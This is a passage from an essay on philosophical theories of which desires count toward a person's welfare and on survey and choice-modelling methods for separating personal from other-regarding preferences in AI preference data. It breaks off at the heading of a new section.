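The argument for the test consists of four cases in which measuring desire by choice gives the wrong result. In the case of *idealistic* desire, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full, the friend eats it, and you crave it all evening, though you would do the same again. You got the outcome you preferred, so a theory based on choice implies that you acted in your own best interest. On the attraction test, you gave up something you really wanted, which is surely the more natural description. The example has to be trivial because,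 if you had died to save five people, a desire theorist could explain your loss by all the later desires you would never satisfy. Giving up a slice of pizza involves no such further loss.

*Compulsive* desires come next. Parfit imagines giving someone a drug that makes them wake each morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, the injection gives no pleasure, and Parfit supplies as much of the drug as they need. By creating a strong desire and satisfying it daily, he seems to benefit them enormously. The philosopher Warren Quinn describes a man whose only oddity is a disposition to turn on any radio he sees. Neither person finds what they seek appealing, so on the attraction test, getting it doesn't benefit them. If the drug did appeal to the addict and had no side effects, Heathwood would accept that it was a benefit, like introducing someone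 to a new hobby.

The *prudential* case is a smoker who quits. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but at each moment he wants even more not to smoke, so he doesn't. Judged by his choices, he has had a wonderful month, because he always got what he most wanted, but he would call it miserable. If an unrelated brain aneurysm then kills him, quitting brought him no later benefit either, and he would have been better off smoking. The attraction test gives this result, since cigarettes appealed to him and abstinence didn't.

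The last case concerns *unlikely possibilities*. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she hears other visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She calmly agrees. She would pay more to avoid that fate than for almost anything else on her mind that day, and she does avoid it, so a theory based on choice implies that she gains hugely from overhearing the remark. But the danger is too remote to stir any feeling in her, so she gains nothing on the attraction test.

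One objection is that satisfying a preference sometimes seems to count even when no feeling is involved. Imagine a perfectly calm being that plays chess and aims to win. Things seem to go better for it when it wins. Heathwood suspects that people who agree are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things and even cries. The being in the example must find nothing appealing and not mind losing, so that it wins the way the chess computer Deep Blue did. Pictured that way, it no longer seems to get anything out of winning. This reply is persuasive for a being that is never attracted to anything. It is less clearly right for a depressed person who has stopped looking forward to anything but still wants to stay in touch with their children. A test that gives this wish no weight could go wrong when the person most needs help.

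Attraction alone does not solve the scope problem. Parfit's sympathy for the stranger was warm, and the thought of the stranger's recovery presumably appealed to him. Heathwood doesn't claim otherwise, and he deals with remote desires separately in other work. He also refuses to exclude other-regarding or moral desires as a class. If a fan's heart's desire is that the team win, a win is good for the fan, even though the desire isn't about the fan's own life. And if you would delight in seeing your friend enjoy the pizza, and would feel guilty eating it yourself, giving it away may be best for you. The same generous choice can therefore benefit one person who makes it and leave another worse off.

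People can also take more pleasure in something they value less. Von Kriegstein reports taking much more pleasure in Germany's victory in the 2014 World Cup than in the rise in life expectancy over the past century, yet would choose the longer lives without hesitation if only one could be real. A record of that choice would not indicate which of the two does more for von Kriegstein's own welfare.

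### For whose sake

In an example from Barrett, a woman who is up for a prestigious award accuses her father of wanting her to win for his sake rather than hers. The accusation is easy to understand but hard to explain with the usual account of desire, on which an agent *A* desires that *x* be the case with strength *s*. Whether the father wants her to win for his sake or hers, *A* and *x* are the same, and *s* may be too. Barrett concludes that desires have a fourth part, the *target* *t*, which is the person for whose sake the agent wants *x*. This gives the full form *D*(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*). Some desires may have no target, such as a wish that there be beauty in the world.

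Under this test, something is good for a person to the extent that they want it as an end in itself and for their own sake. If a father wants his daughter to win an award with strength 6 for her sake and strength 2 for his own, only the 2 counts toward his own good. People normally want a stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit the people who want it. Someone who ruins their own life out of duty usually acts for the sake of others or of nobody in particular, so the ruin is a real loss to them. But someone who wants to be morally upright for their own sake does gain by becoming so, as they would from any other personal project.

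Barrett argues that a preference's target, the person for whose sake it is held, is separate from whether its object is wanted as a means or an end. Suppose a friend's child is in danger, and you want the child to be safe as an end in itself. You could still want this for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for no one's in particular. Barrett offers this case in reply to the objection that the father who wants the award "for his own sake" may just want to feel parental pride, with the award as a means to it.

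The natural counterexample changes the target in the original case, so that you meet a stranger on a train and want them to recover for *your* sake. The test now implies that their recovery improves your life, which looks as odd as before. Barrett answers that it depends on the details. If you felt at once that you had met a kindred spirit, you may have come to care about this person as people care about a partner, and then it isn't so odd that you gain. Without such a connection, the desire is merely bizarre, like the desire to count blades of grass. This is a fair way to narrow the problem, but it means the test needs a separate theory of worthless desires before anyone can apply it to every case.

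Parents are a harder case for the test. Von Kriegstein, writing some years earlier against a related proposal, argued that people benefit when their children prosper, even if they want it purely for the children's sake. If so, the test excludes the very parents whose love is least selfish. Barrett thinks close relationships give people both selfish and unselfish desires. For example, a parent can beg a child to wear a helmet and truthfully add that the request is selfish. This seems right about most parents, but it is a psychological claim that researchers could check by asking them. If a parent really had only the unselfish desire, Barrett would have to say that the child's recovery brings the parent only relief.

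Another objection is that the test is circular. If wanting something for my own sake means wanting it because it would be good for me, the test defines what is good for me in terms of what is good for me. Barrett denies that "for my own sake" means this. A parent can tell a rich, contented and villainous son that they want him to become a good person for his own sake, even if that would make him worse off. So a person can want something for someone's sake without thinking it would make that person better off.

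The example answers the charge, but it has a consequence that Barrett doesn't dwell on. The son might have a change of heart and want to be good for his own sake, while believing that it will make his life go worse. The test still counts his success as a gain in welfare, although other losses may outweigh it. Asking people "whose sake do you want this for?" may therefore get different answers from asking "would this make your own life better?", and only the first question applies the test as Barrett states it.

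The rater from the first section, whose sister has an eating disorder, wanted nobody to get a fasting schedule. She could want this for her sister's sake, her own or the public's. The wish has the same content in each case, but a developer could learn about her welfare from it only to the extent that she wants it for her own sake.

### Counting everything

Lukas thinks that these tests are unnecessary, and that desire theorists should accept that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. Lukas argues in part that every restriction either fails to remove the odd cases or gives up the breadth that made the theory attractive. The awareness test excludes the businessman's case. A rule that a person must still hold the desire when it comes true excludes hopes about the past. Lukas imagines learning that soldiers had abducted a great-aunt during the Second World War, and hoping that they didn't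 torture or kill her. It seems strange to say that this hope can't count because the events were over before it began.

The philosopher James Griffin suggests a more tempting restriction, which counts only a person's central ends. Their children's prosperity is usually one of these, and a stranger's success usually isn't. Lukas tests this by making the stranger's cure Parfit's great aim. Parfit offers the stranger some encouraging words and enrols in medical school so that he can do more, but then dies. Years later the stranger, close to suicide, remembers those words, starts taking the medicine and recovers. Parfit has achieved a central end, but Lukas sees no reason why anyone who found the original recovery irrelevant to Parfit should think differently about this one.

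Not everybody shares that reaction. Von Kriegstein describes a person who never learns of the stranger's recovery but helped to bring it about. In one version the person secretly gave some money, and in another they devoted most of their time to a research foundation for the disease. Von Kriegstein thinks the recovery matters somewhat to the person's welfare in the first version and a good deal more in the second. Relevance is then a matter of degree. Until people believe they have what they want, it depends on how far they have committed themselves to getting it. After that, it depends on how pleasant they find the thought. An idle wish has no relevance, so this view excludes the original case of the stranger without a separate rule.

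Shelly Kagan offers a principled argument for leaving the stranger out. Kagan holds that a benefit to a person must change the person, that a person is just a body and a mind, and that a distant cure changes neither. Lukas replies that welfare measures how good a *life* is, and a life includes a person's relations to other things. An exact duplicate of you, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would have your body and mind but no children, house or job. If having those things is part of your life, then the fact that something you want is the case may be part of it too.

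Lukas tries to explain away the intuition that a wish about someone met once on a train has no effect on the wisher's welfare. Over a lifetime people have an enormous number of desires, and most of the strong ones are about themselves, their families and their work. The tennis player Roger Federer has thousands of desires about tennis, and how well his life goes depends largely on whether they come true. The wish about the stranger is a single, mild desire. If someone has 1,000 other desires with an average strength of 5, and this wish has a strength of 2, it makes up about 0.04 per cent of the total. Lukas's explanation is that people correctly notice that the wish's effect on their welfare is negligible and mistakenly conclude that it has none.

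The explanation by size works for mild wishes, and Lukas stipulates that Parfit's wish was mild, but Parfit described it as strong. Ruth's wish for the patients was also strong, since she gave half her savings. If it is among the strongest she has, the unrestricted sum implies that their recovery greatly improves her life, even if she never hears about it. Many people would find that just as hard to believe as a small improvement, and the explanation by size can't account for their doubt. Strong wishes about distant people are also the most important for a welfare measure to get right, because they can move large amounts of money.

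The unrestricted view also has an odd result about old desires. A man once had a desire of strength 10 to retire to Florida, and now has a desire of strength 1 to live elsewhere. If he moves to Florida, he gains 10 and loses 1, so his life as a whole goes better by 9, even though he no longer wants to be there. Lukas accepts this result and thinks it seems odd because the example is unrealistic. A real man would have many reasons for changing his mind, such as family, the heat and a fear of alligators, and each would bring desires that living in Florida would frustrate. That is probably true of most people, but anyone who applied the view to ten years of stored choices would have to find those newer desires before acting on the old one.

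### Sympathy and commitment

Sen leaves *sympathies* and *commitments* out of the standard of living. *Rational fools* also uses both terms, but defines commitment more strictly, as choosing something that one believes will leave one worse off than another available option. Someone who is made ill by knowing that others are being tortured feels sympathy, while someone who doesn't feel worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it has a commitment.

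Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair. When the other boy asks which he would have taken, he says the small one, and the other replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he has. The first boy would have chosen the small apple whether he acted out of sympathy or out of commitment, perhaps to good manners. If he would have acted out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. But his anger suggests that he would have acted out of commitment and that he wanted the large apple all along.

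This distinction differs from the one between selfish and altruistic motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a man too ill to use his theatre ticket, who rings the box office so that someone else can have it. He acts purely for another person's good but gives up nothing, so this isn't commitment in Sen's sense. The entry also describes someone who returns a borrowed book on time only because they promised to. That motive is moral but not altruistic, and it becomes a commitment if keeping the promise requires them to give something up.

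Sen defines sympathy and commitment by their effect on welfare, so they can't serve as a test of which desires affect welfare. Applying the terms requires settling that question first, and each test separates sympathy from commitment differently.

Under the existence test, a sympathetic person's wish that the torture stop does not count, but their wish to be free of their own distress does. The test correctly excludes a commitment to an outcome, but it wrongly includes a commitment to doing something oneself, such as keeping one's word, because one must exist to do it. Under the awareness test, both sympathy and commitment count once the person learns that they got what they wanted. The boy who knowingly gives away the large apple because manners require it would count as better off, unless the test also requires him to be pleased.

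The attraction test comes closer to Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. Sympathy usually involves real feeling, while the typical commitment is cool or grudging and adds nothing to a person's welfare. But someone may do a duty enthusiastically. Heathwood would count their success as good for them, so the act is a commitment only if they still expect to be worse off overall.

Under Barrett's test, commitments normally fall outside a person's welfare, since people make them for others' sake or for no one's. Sympathy involves two desires, and only the wish to stop feeling ill counts, because it is for one's own sake. The wish that the victims be safe is for theirs. On the unrestricted view, every successful commitment benefits the person who made it, and it can leave them worse off overall only if it keeps them from getting enough of the other things they want, now or later.

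### The same wishes under each test

Five wishes show where the positions differ. A mother wants her daughter to win a school award, mostly for the girl's sake and partly for her own, and looks forward to hearing about it. A man likes the thought of his friends visiting his grave and wants it for his own sake. A football fan wants his team to win for his own sake and is watching the match. A woman wants a distant forest to survive because it is beautiful. The idea delights her, but she will never see the forest or hear what becomes of it. Another man has promised to help an acquaintance move house and gives up a concert he longed to hear. He helps only because he gave his word, takes no pleasure in it, and would soon have got over the guilt of staying away.

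Barrett's own-sake test and Heathwood's attraction test fail in different cases, so they are useful together. The forest delights the woman, so the attraction test alone counts its survival as good for her, but the own-sake test excludes it. Lois surely wants for her own sake not to end up inside a dinosaur, and the attraction test is needed to show that a calm thought about it did her no good. Barrett leaves room for additions of this kind. A measure that counted only what people want for their own sake, in proportion to how much it appeals to them, would handle most of the examples in this section better than any single test. It would still miss the gain, if there is one, to a parent who wants a child's recovery only for the child's sake, and it might miss what matters to someone too depressed to find anything appealing.

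This test would also be hard for whoever collects the data, since a record of choices doesn't show what the person wanted or why it appealed to them. In the table, "yes" means that getting the thing is itself good for the person, apart from any pleasure or relief that follows. The last row lists what a value-learning system would have to find out.

| Wish | Existence test | Awareness test | Attraction test | Own-sake test | No restriction |
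|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's award | No | Yes, once the mother hears | Yes | Only the part she wants for her own sake | Yes |
| Visits to one's grave | No | No | Yes, unless the desire must last until the visit | Left open; Barrett leans towards no | Yes |
| A football team's win | No | Yes, once the fan knows the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A distant forest | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
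| A promise kept at a cost | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **What a learner needs to know** | Exactly what the person wants, and whether it could happen without them | What the person knows or believes about the outcome | How much the outcome appeals to them, apart from what they would choose | For whose sake they want it, and how strongly in each case | Every desire, its strength, and whether it came true, even after the person's death |

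## Asking questions that separate personal from other-regarding preferences

A developer who needs to know for whose sake people want things, or how much those things appeal to them, can ask, and it is easiest to ask while collecting the data. Pairwise comparisons don't give developers this information, because annotators cannot mark a choice as personal or public. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue this point but did not test it by experiment. They measured what people write when the format is open.

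Their material comes from PRISM, a dataset that includes a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. One question asked them to imagine instructing an AI language model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should always show and anything they did not want to see. The answers averaged 40 words. One researcher coded every answer for the values in it, marking each value as wanted, unwanted or mixed, and a second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers. The two agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

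Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. People disagreed about some features. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned guardrails, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected.

Respondents could write about themselves or about everybody, and they did both. One wanted replies that fitted their own religious views, while another wanted AI to guide every human being in a way that also helps society. A few noted that what a user wants can differ from the greater good. But the researchers sorted the answers by value and did not record who each wish was for. For example, 21 per cent of respondents wanted AI to keep people free from danger. The code for that value covers both warning a user about a disturbing topic and refusing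 to help terrorists, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents had their own safety in mind.

An answer that doesn't mention other people is also hard to interpret. The respondent may still care about them, or may assume that the system will be safe anyway. The whole survey had about 20 questions and took a median of 13 minutes, so people gave whatever answers came to mind first. An open question lets people distinguish personal from other-regarding preferences, but most won't do so unless the question asks them to.

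### "For you" and "for everyone"

The simplest remedy is to tell raters which standpoint to answer from. In the fasting case, a developer could ask "If you had sent this message, which answer would you want?" and then "Which answer should the assistant give to everyone who sends it?" A rater who picks the schedule the first time and the cautious answer the second time is being cautious on other people's behalf.

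OpenAI came close to asking both questions when it collected the CoVal data. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers first by their own values and preferences, then by what would be best for the world, and wrote a reason for each ranking. The 1,012 participants did this 18,384 times. Hitzig and colleagues mainly analyzed the participants' criteria and left the rankings mostly to other researchers.

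One prompt in the data, which asks whether people should stop eating beef, shows how the method can fail. Of the 14 participants who ranked the answers, eight gave the same ranking both times, and only one put a different answer clearly first. Their written reasons suggest that some participants did not separate the two questions, so the matching rankings may not mean that most of them want for the world what they want for themselves. Under the personal heading, one participant wrote about the cultural heritage of large groups, and another wrote that people should decide for themselves. A third gave the same reason, word for word, under both headings.

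The instructions invited this, because a person's "own values" include their moral views. Across the whole dataset, participants also said they were not at all likely to send 41 per cent of the prompts they assessed, so it is unclear what personal outcome they were ranking in those cases. The personal ranking always came first, and some people may have repeated it in the second ranking. A more precise first question would specify that only the rater will receive the answer and bear its consequences.

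*Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's report on how it revised its rules for model behaviour after this exercise, describes the study as designed to reveal individual preferences. Participants did not necessarily consider social effects such as large-scale targeted political persuasion, so OpenAI wanted more deliberation and expert input before it made larger changes.

Health economists have run a cleaner test. In *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025) asked members of the UK public to choose between pairs of lives that differed in health, loneliness, spending money, employment, housing and neighbourhood safety. In one survey, 1,020 people chose for themselves. In the other, 3,009 people chose which life policy makers should try to bring about for a group of people living in the UK. The wording was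 otherwise nearly identical. To compare the results, the researchers calculated how much monthly spending money respondents would give up for each other aspect of life.

The values from the two surveys differed significantly for employment and housing, but not for physical health, mental health, loneliness or safety. People choosing for themselves preferred being retired to caring for an ill or disabled relative, while people choosing for others ranked caring above retirement. A natural explanation is that a carer bears the burden while somebody else gets much of the benefit, and a question about one's own life leaves out that benefit. Some of the gap may instead arise because the two samples differed in employment status and in how many respondents had children.

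For a developer, this is fairly encouraging about health, but it is a warning about anything with large effects on third parties. It also shows that wording the questions takes a lot of work. Before the main survey, the researchers interviewed six people as they answered the social version, and some talked about their own retirement or illness. The researchers therefore reminded respondents in the final version that they might have a personal preference, but that the survey was about something a bit different. They also avoided asking which of two groups should be better off, because the answer would mix judgements about which outcome is better and which is fairer. The question "What should the assistant do for everyone?" has the same ambiguity.

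Even respondents who set aside their own circumstances can answer from several positions. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how people value health gains for children, points out that members of the public use the health service, pay for it and are citizens of the country that runs it. It therefore asks respondents to imagine advising a healthcare decision maker. Researchers more often ask about the respondent's own benefit, as in 78.1 per cent of the studies in *A systematic review on the direct approach*, which covers research on what people would pay for health gains. But the review favours the social standpoint where the public funds health care collectively.

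Evidence from feedback on AI answers is weaker, because the datasets being compared differ in much more than wording. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three datasets to see whether people reward answers that validate the user. People often rewarded such answers in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the user. In Community Alignment, annotators often penalised them. People may well like agreement more when they are in the user's position, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and participants.

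*Beyond Preferences* (2026, not the similarly titled paper on social roles) counts keywords in annotators' reasons for choosing between concrete answers and in PRISM respondents' general statements about AI. Fairness terms appeared in 0.7 per cent of the reasons and 11.5 per cent of the general statements. Safety terms appeared in 2.5 and 10.7 per cent, respectively. General questions seem to draw out more concern for the public, or perhaps everyday prompts seldom raise questions of fairness, so the annotators had no reason to mention it.

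### Changing one person's outcome at a time

A developer can also keep the standpoint the same and change who receives the outcome. To isolate the respondent's own stake, the developer might ask, "Your assistant will stop giving fasting schedules, but everyone else's will stay the same. Do you want this change?" Economists make a similar distinction when they value safety. *Is prevention of suicide worth less?* explains that the amount people will pay for a private good that affects only their own risk reflects how they trade their own wealth against that risk. Their willingness to pay for a public good can also include concern for others.

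A respondent may have other-regarding motives even when the question is about his own outcome. A father might want the block on his own tablet because his teenage daughter borrows it, or pay for a safer car because his children depend on him. The question needs to specify that nobody else uses the device, but no wording can exclude concern for his children from his reasons for staying healthy.

The reverse question holds the respondent's own outcome fixed: "Everyone else's assistant will stop giving fasting schedules. Yours will stay as it is. Do you want this change?" A yes shows an other-regarding preference. As a follow-up, an interviewer can ask whether the respondent would still want the change if the other users understood the risks and wanted the schedules anyway. Someone who says yes again may be a *paternalistic altruist*, who cares about what other people get whether or not they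 want it. A non-paternalistic altruist would defer to the users' preferences. The follow-up won't distinguish the paternalist from someone who just dislikes the idea of fasting.

Researchers in the Netherlands compared how much people would pay for health gains when they might benefit themselves and when only others would. *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective* reports averages of €35,800 to €95,300 per quality-adjusted life year (equivalent to one year in full health) when respondents might benefit, and €27,800 to €65,100 when only others would, depending on how the analysis weighted probabilities. The averages are 29 to 46 per cent higher when respondents might benefit, but individual answers varied so much that the difference is only about 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect.

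The difference between the two amounts is between a fifth and a third of the total. Treating it as the respondent's own stake assumes that people add their motives together and that "other people" means strangers. *Willingness to pay for health gains* describes a survey about an early warning system for disease outbreaks in which some scenarios protected only children, or only people of the opposite sex. These scenarios exclude the respondent but can include a son or a wife. A parent's answer about "children" may therefore include some of the preferences most likely to concern the parent personally.

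When a question doesn't describe the person affected, respondents also decide for themselves whom to picture. *Valuing child and adolescent health* describes focus groups in which people asked to consider a child's illness pictured their own child, a sick child they had known, or nobody real. When asked about "another adult", many pictured an older relative. A developer who wants to learn people's preferences about strangers should therefore describe one, such as an adult in another city whom the respondent has never met.

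A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much the other person matters to the respondent. If a survey asks people to divide something between themselves and somebody else, many may keep all of it even if they care a little about the other person. *Altruism by age and social proximity* avoids this problem by using a forced choice. Respondents choose whether a company gives safety products, which lower the chance of dying in the next ten years, to them or to another person. If someone would keep one product for herself rather than let the other person have three, but would give it up so that they could have five, she values a product for them at between a fifth and a third of one for herself. This valuation doesn't show her motive, and she may overstate it if she thinks the researcher will admire generosity.

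### An outcome the respondent never hears about

A preference about other people may be partly a preference for hearing good news about them. To remove that part, a researcher can specify that the respondent won't learn the outcome: "The change will apply only in a country you will never visit, and nobody will tell you what happened. Do you still want it?"

Suppose a donor would give £20 towards an eye operation if the charity will tell her the result, and £15 if it won't. The £5 difference is roughly what the report is worth to her. If she would give nothing without a report, she is probably paying for the news. A developer who applies the awareness test can use this comparison.

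The remaining £15 is harder to interpret. Some of it may pay for the pleasure of giving, which she feels at once, even if the charity never contacts her. A preference that survives the stipulation can also still matter to someone's welfare. The deceived businessman's wish for his wife's love, for example, would surely survive it. Respondents may also fail to imagine the silence, because they have to picture the patient seeing again in order to answer, and they may respond to that picture.

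### Asking for whose sake

The most direct question comes after the rater has chosen: "You preferred the cautious answer. For whose sake did you want it? Divide ten points between yourself, the person who asked, someone you know, people in general, and nobody in particular." This question comes closest to the own-sake test, and the points let raters report mixed motives. For example, a rater might give two points to herself and eight to her sister, a split that none of the earlier questions could reveal.

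This method depends heavily on raters knowing their motives and reporting them honestly. They may say they chose an answer "for the person who asked" because that sounds better than "for myself". The options may also suggest motives that they would not otherwise have thought of. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made criteria in CoVal could have had a similar anchoring effect, and that participants differed greatly in how well they could put what they wanted into words. Raters can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research showing that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Someone who chose such an answer for its confident tone might honestly say that they chose it for its accuracy.

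An interview can probe further than a form. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how a model should respond to three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. The aim was to find the criteria that matter to people in themselves and set aside merely practical ones. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for example, you need it to be open, but you value it for allowing an intimate conversation. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well.

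Barrett's case of the friend's child showed that identifying a person's end does not establish whom it is for. An interviewer could ask whom it is for at this point, when the person has already given some thought to what they care about.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Asking people why they prefer something assumes that they do prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotation responses into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view. A *constructed preference* is put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it. Only a *genuine preference* reflects an attitude the person already held.

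Researchers found 683 pairs of very similar items in PRISM that the same annotator had rated, and in 136 of them the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Among 44 cases in which both the prompt and the reply were identical, they classified 57 per cent as non-attitudes, 32 per cent as constructed preferences, 9 per cent as artifacts and 2 per cent as genuine but unsettled preferences. One annotator had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

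These percentages do not describe RLHF data in general, because the sample of 44 included only cases whose scores already disagreed. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often ratings are consistent. When annotators rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning, the scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time and differed by more than 30 points 16.7 per cent of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Inattention probably explains some of this, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

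Asking raters about their motives can make preference data look better than they are if some raters had no preference. Suppose 100 raters choose the cautious answer and must then say whether they chose it for themselves or for others. Sixty have a real preference, 45 for their own sake and 15 for the sake of others. The other 40 have no preference and pick a motive at random, so the data include motives for preferences they never had. The data would show about 65 personal choices and 35 other-regarding ones, although the split among raters with a preference is 45 to 15, or three to one.

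When raters construct their preferences while answering, the follow-up question can also change those preferences. After being asked about the public, a rater who hadn't considered other people may start to do so on the next item. Developers can reduce this effect by asking about motive only after the choice, and by offering "no preference" and "don't know" as answers. They can also repeat a few items some days later and rely on the stated motive only if both it and the choice stay the same. This costs money, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. Repetition won't identify raters who consistently misread their own motives.

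### Inferring values from other values

No survey can cover every outcome that people care about, and behaviour reveals preferences about even fewer. De Font-Reaulx has never had to flee a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could learn from his actions that he doesn't want to find one there. He calls this the *value generalization problem*. It gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has had the chance to choose or reject. Statistical prediction works for music, where a service can compare millions of listeners, but there is little data to predict from when an outcome is unprecedented or highly personal.

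People manage anyway. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion either, because nearly everyone values their health and a scorpion threatens it. His proposal is for AI systems to reason in the same way, from values they already know to values they have not observed. The value of an outcome *o* is what the person attaches to it for itself, *r*(*o*), plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they care about:

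$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of *o* on an outcome *x* is the expected value of *x* happening or not happening if *o* occurs, minus the same expected value if *o* doesn't occur.

Suppose the rater whose sister has an eating disorder is considering a rule, *o*, that the assistant gives nobody a fasting schedule. She values her sister staying well at 10 and her sister not staying well at 0, and she believes the rule would raise the chance that her sister stays well from 0.7 to 0.9. Her sister's health then contributes 10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.7 = 2 to the value of the rule. If she values strangers' health at 5 and expects the rule to improve their chances by 0.1, that adds 0.5, for a total of 2.5. A system could predict from these values and beliefs that she would favour the rule, without asking her about it. If her answers put the rule's total value at 3, the remaining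 0.5 suggests that she also wants the rule for its own sake, or that the system has missed one of her reasons.

The links show which of her wishes depend on which others, and questions about motive are often meant to find that out. They don't show for whose sake she wants her sister to be well. The formula gives each outcome a value but doesn't include a target, the person for whose sake she wants it, so a developer would have to add one and ask her who it is.

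The method also depends on people's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they think it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke. Correcting a false belief can at least help the developer check a motive. If the rater learns that her sister has no access to the assistant, her support for the rule should fall from 3 to 1, since 2 units depended on her sister. If it stays at 3, the developer has probably misunderstood why she wanted the rule.

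## Estimating the two parts from observed choices

Most preference data are collected without asking people about their motives, and people who are asked may misjudge them. Choices alone can still reveal something about motive if they affect both the chooser and someone else, and the two outcomes vary separately. Economists have long studied such choices with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much each of the two players gets and the other has no say. Since the other player can't bargain or retaliate, the decision mostly reflects how the chooser values the outcomes.

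### Four weights and a choice rule

Suppose Nadia chooses between two outcomes, each of which gives *s* points to her and *o* points to a stranger. A common form for her utility is

$$U(s,o) = w\,s + a\,o - e\,\max(o-s,\,0) - g\,\max(s-o,\,0)$$

Here *w* is the weight on Nadia's own payoff, and *a*, her altruism, is the weight on the stranger's. *e* is how much she dislikes getting less than the stranger, and *g* is how much she dislikes getting more. Economists call these envy and guilt, although the guilt term applies even if she has done nothing wrong. Any of the weights can be negative. If *a* is below zero, Nadia would rather the stranger got less, even when she gains nothing by it.

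People don't always pick the option they like better, so the model also needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax rule:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{U(A)/\tau}}{e^{U(A)/\tau} + e^{U(B)/\tau}}$$

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not envy. The temperature τ sets how random the choices are. When τ is high, Nadia picks each option about equally often, and when it is low, she nearly always picks the one with the higher utility. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the utility gap divided by τ.

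Suppose Nadia chooses (3,3) over (5,1), where each pair gives her points first and the stranger's second. She gives up two points, and the stranger gets two more. We set *w* to 1. If altruism is her only other motive, 3 + 3*a* must exceed 5 + *a*, so *a* is above 1. If her only other motive is instead a dislike of being ahead, 3 must exceed 5 − 4*g*, so *g* is above 0.5. An altruism weight of 1.5 and a guilt weight of 0.75 both make (3,3) better by one unit. At a temperature of 1, she would choose it 73 per cent of the time in either case, so repeating this choice would never show which motive she has.

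A choice between (3,5) and (3,3) would help distinguish the two explanations, because Nadia's own payoff is the same either way. With an altruism weight of 1.5, (3,5) is better by three units and she takes it 95 per cent of the time. If she only dislikes being ahead, she is indifferent, because she isn't ahead in either outcome, and she takes each half the time. A Bayesian learner that began with equal probabilities for the two explanations would assign altruism a probability of 66 per cent after she picked (3,5) once, and 96 per cent after she picked it five times in a row. If she picked (3,3) the first time, the probability of altruism would drop to 9 per cent.

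### Different weights, same choices

The example works because it compares two pure cases. Nadia might instead be both altruistic and envious. She would then like (3,5) because the stranger gets more, but dislike it because she gets less than the stranger. If the two motives have equal weight, she is indifferent between (3,5) and (3,3), just like someone who only dislikes being ahead.

More varied choices don't solve this problem. The table gives the utility of four outcomes for two people with very different weights.

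| Outcome (self, other) | *w* = 1, *a* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5, *g* = 0.1 | *w* = 1.5, *a* = 0, *e* = 0, *g* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (5,1) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| (3,3) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (3,5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (1,5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The middle column describes someone generous and envious, and the right-hand column describes someone who has no altruism and dislikes being ahead. Their utilities agree for every pair of payoffs, so they would make every choice with the same probability. In general, adding any number to *w* and *g* and subtracting the same number from *a* and *e* leaves every utility unchanged, because the changes in the two gap terms cancel the changes in the other two. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*, meaning that we could not tell which explanation is true even with unlimited data of this kind.

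The choices do determine how much a point for the stranger matters in each position. When the chooser is ahead, it adds *a* + *g*, which is 0.6 for both people in the table. When the chooser is behind, it adds *a* − *e*, which is zero for both. In *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) use a function by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin that gives the other person's payoff only these two weights. The weights don't show whether people who help someone with less do so from kindness or from discomfort at having more.

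Separating the two requires a further assumption, usually about curvature. For example, if a gap of four points bothers people more than twice as much as a gap of two, a constant weight on the stranger's payoff can no longer produce the same choices as their dislike of the gap.

### An experiment with random payoffs

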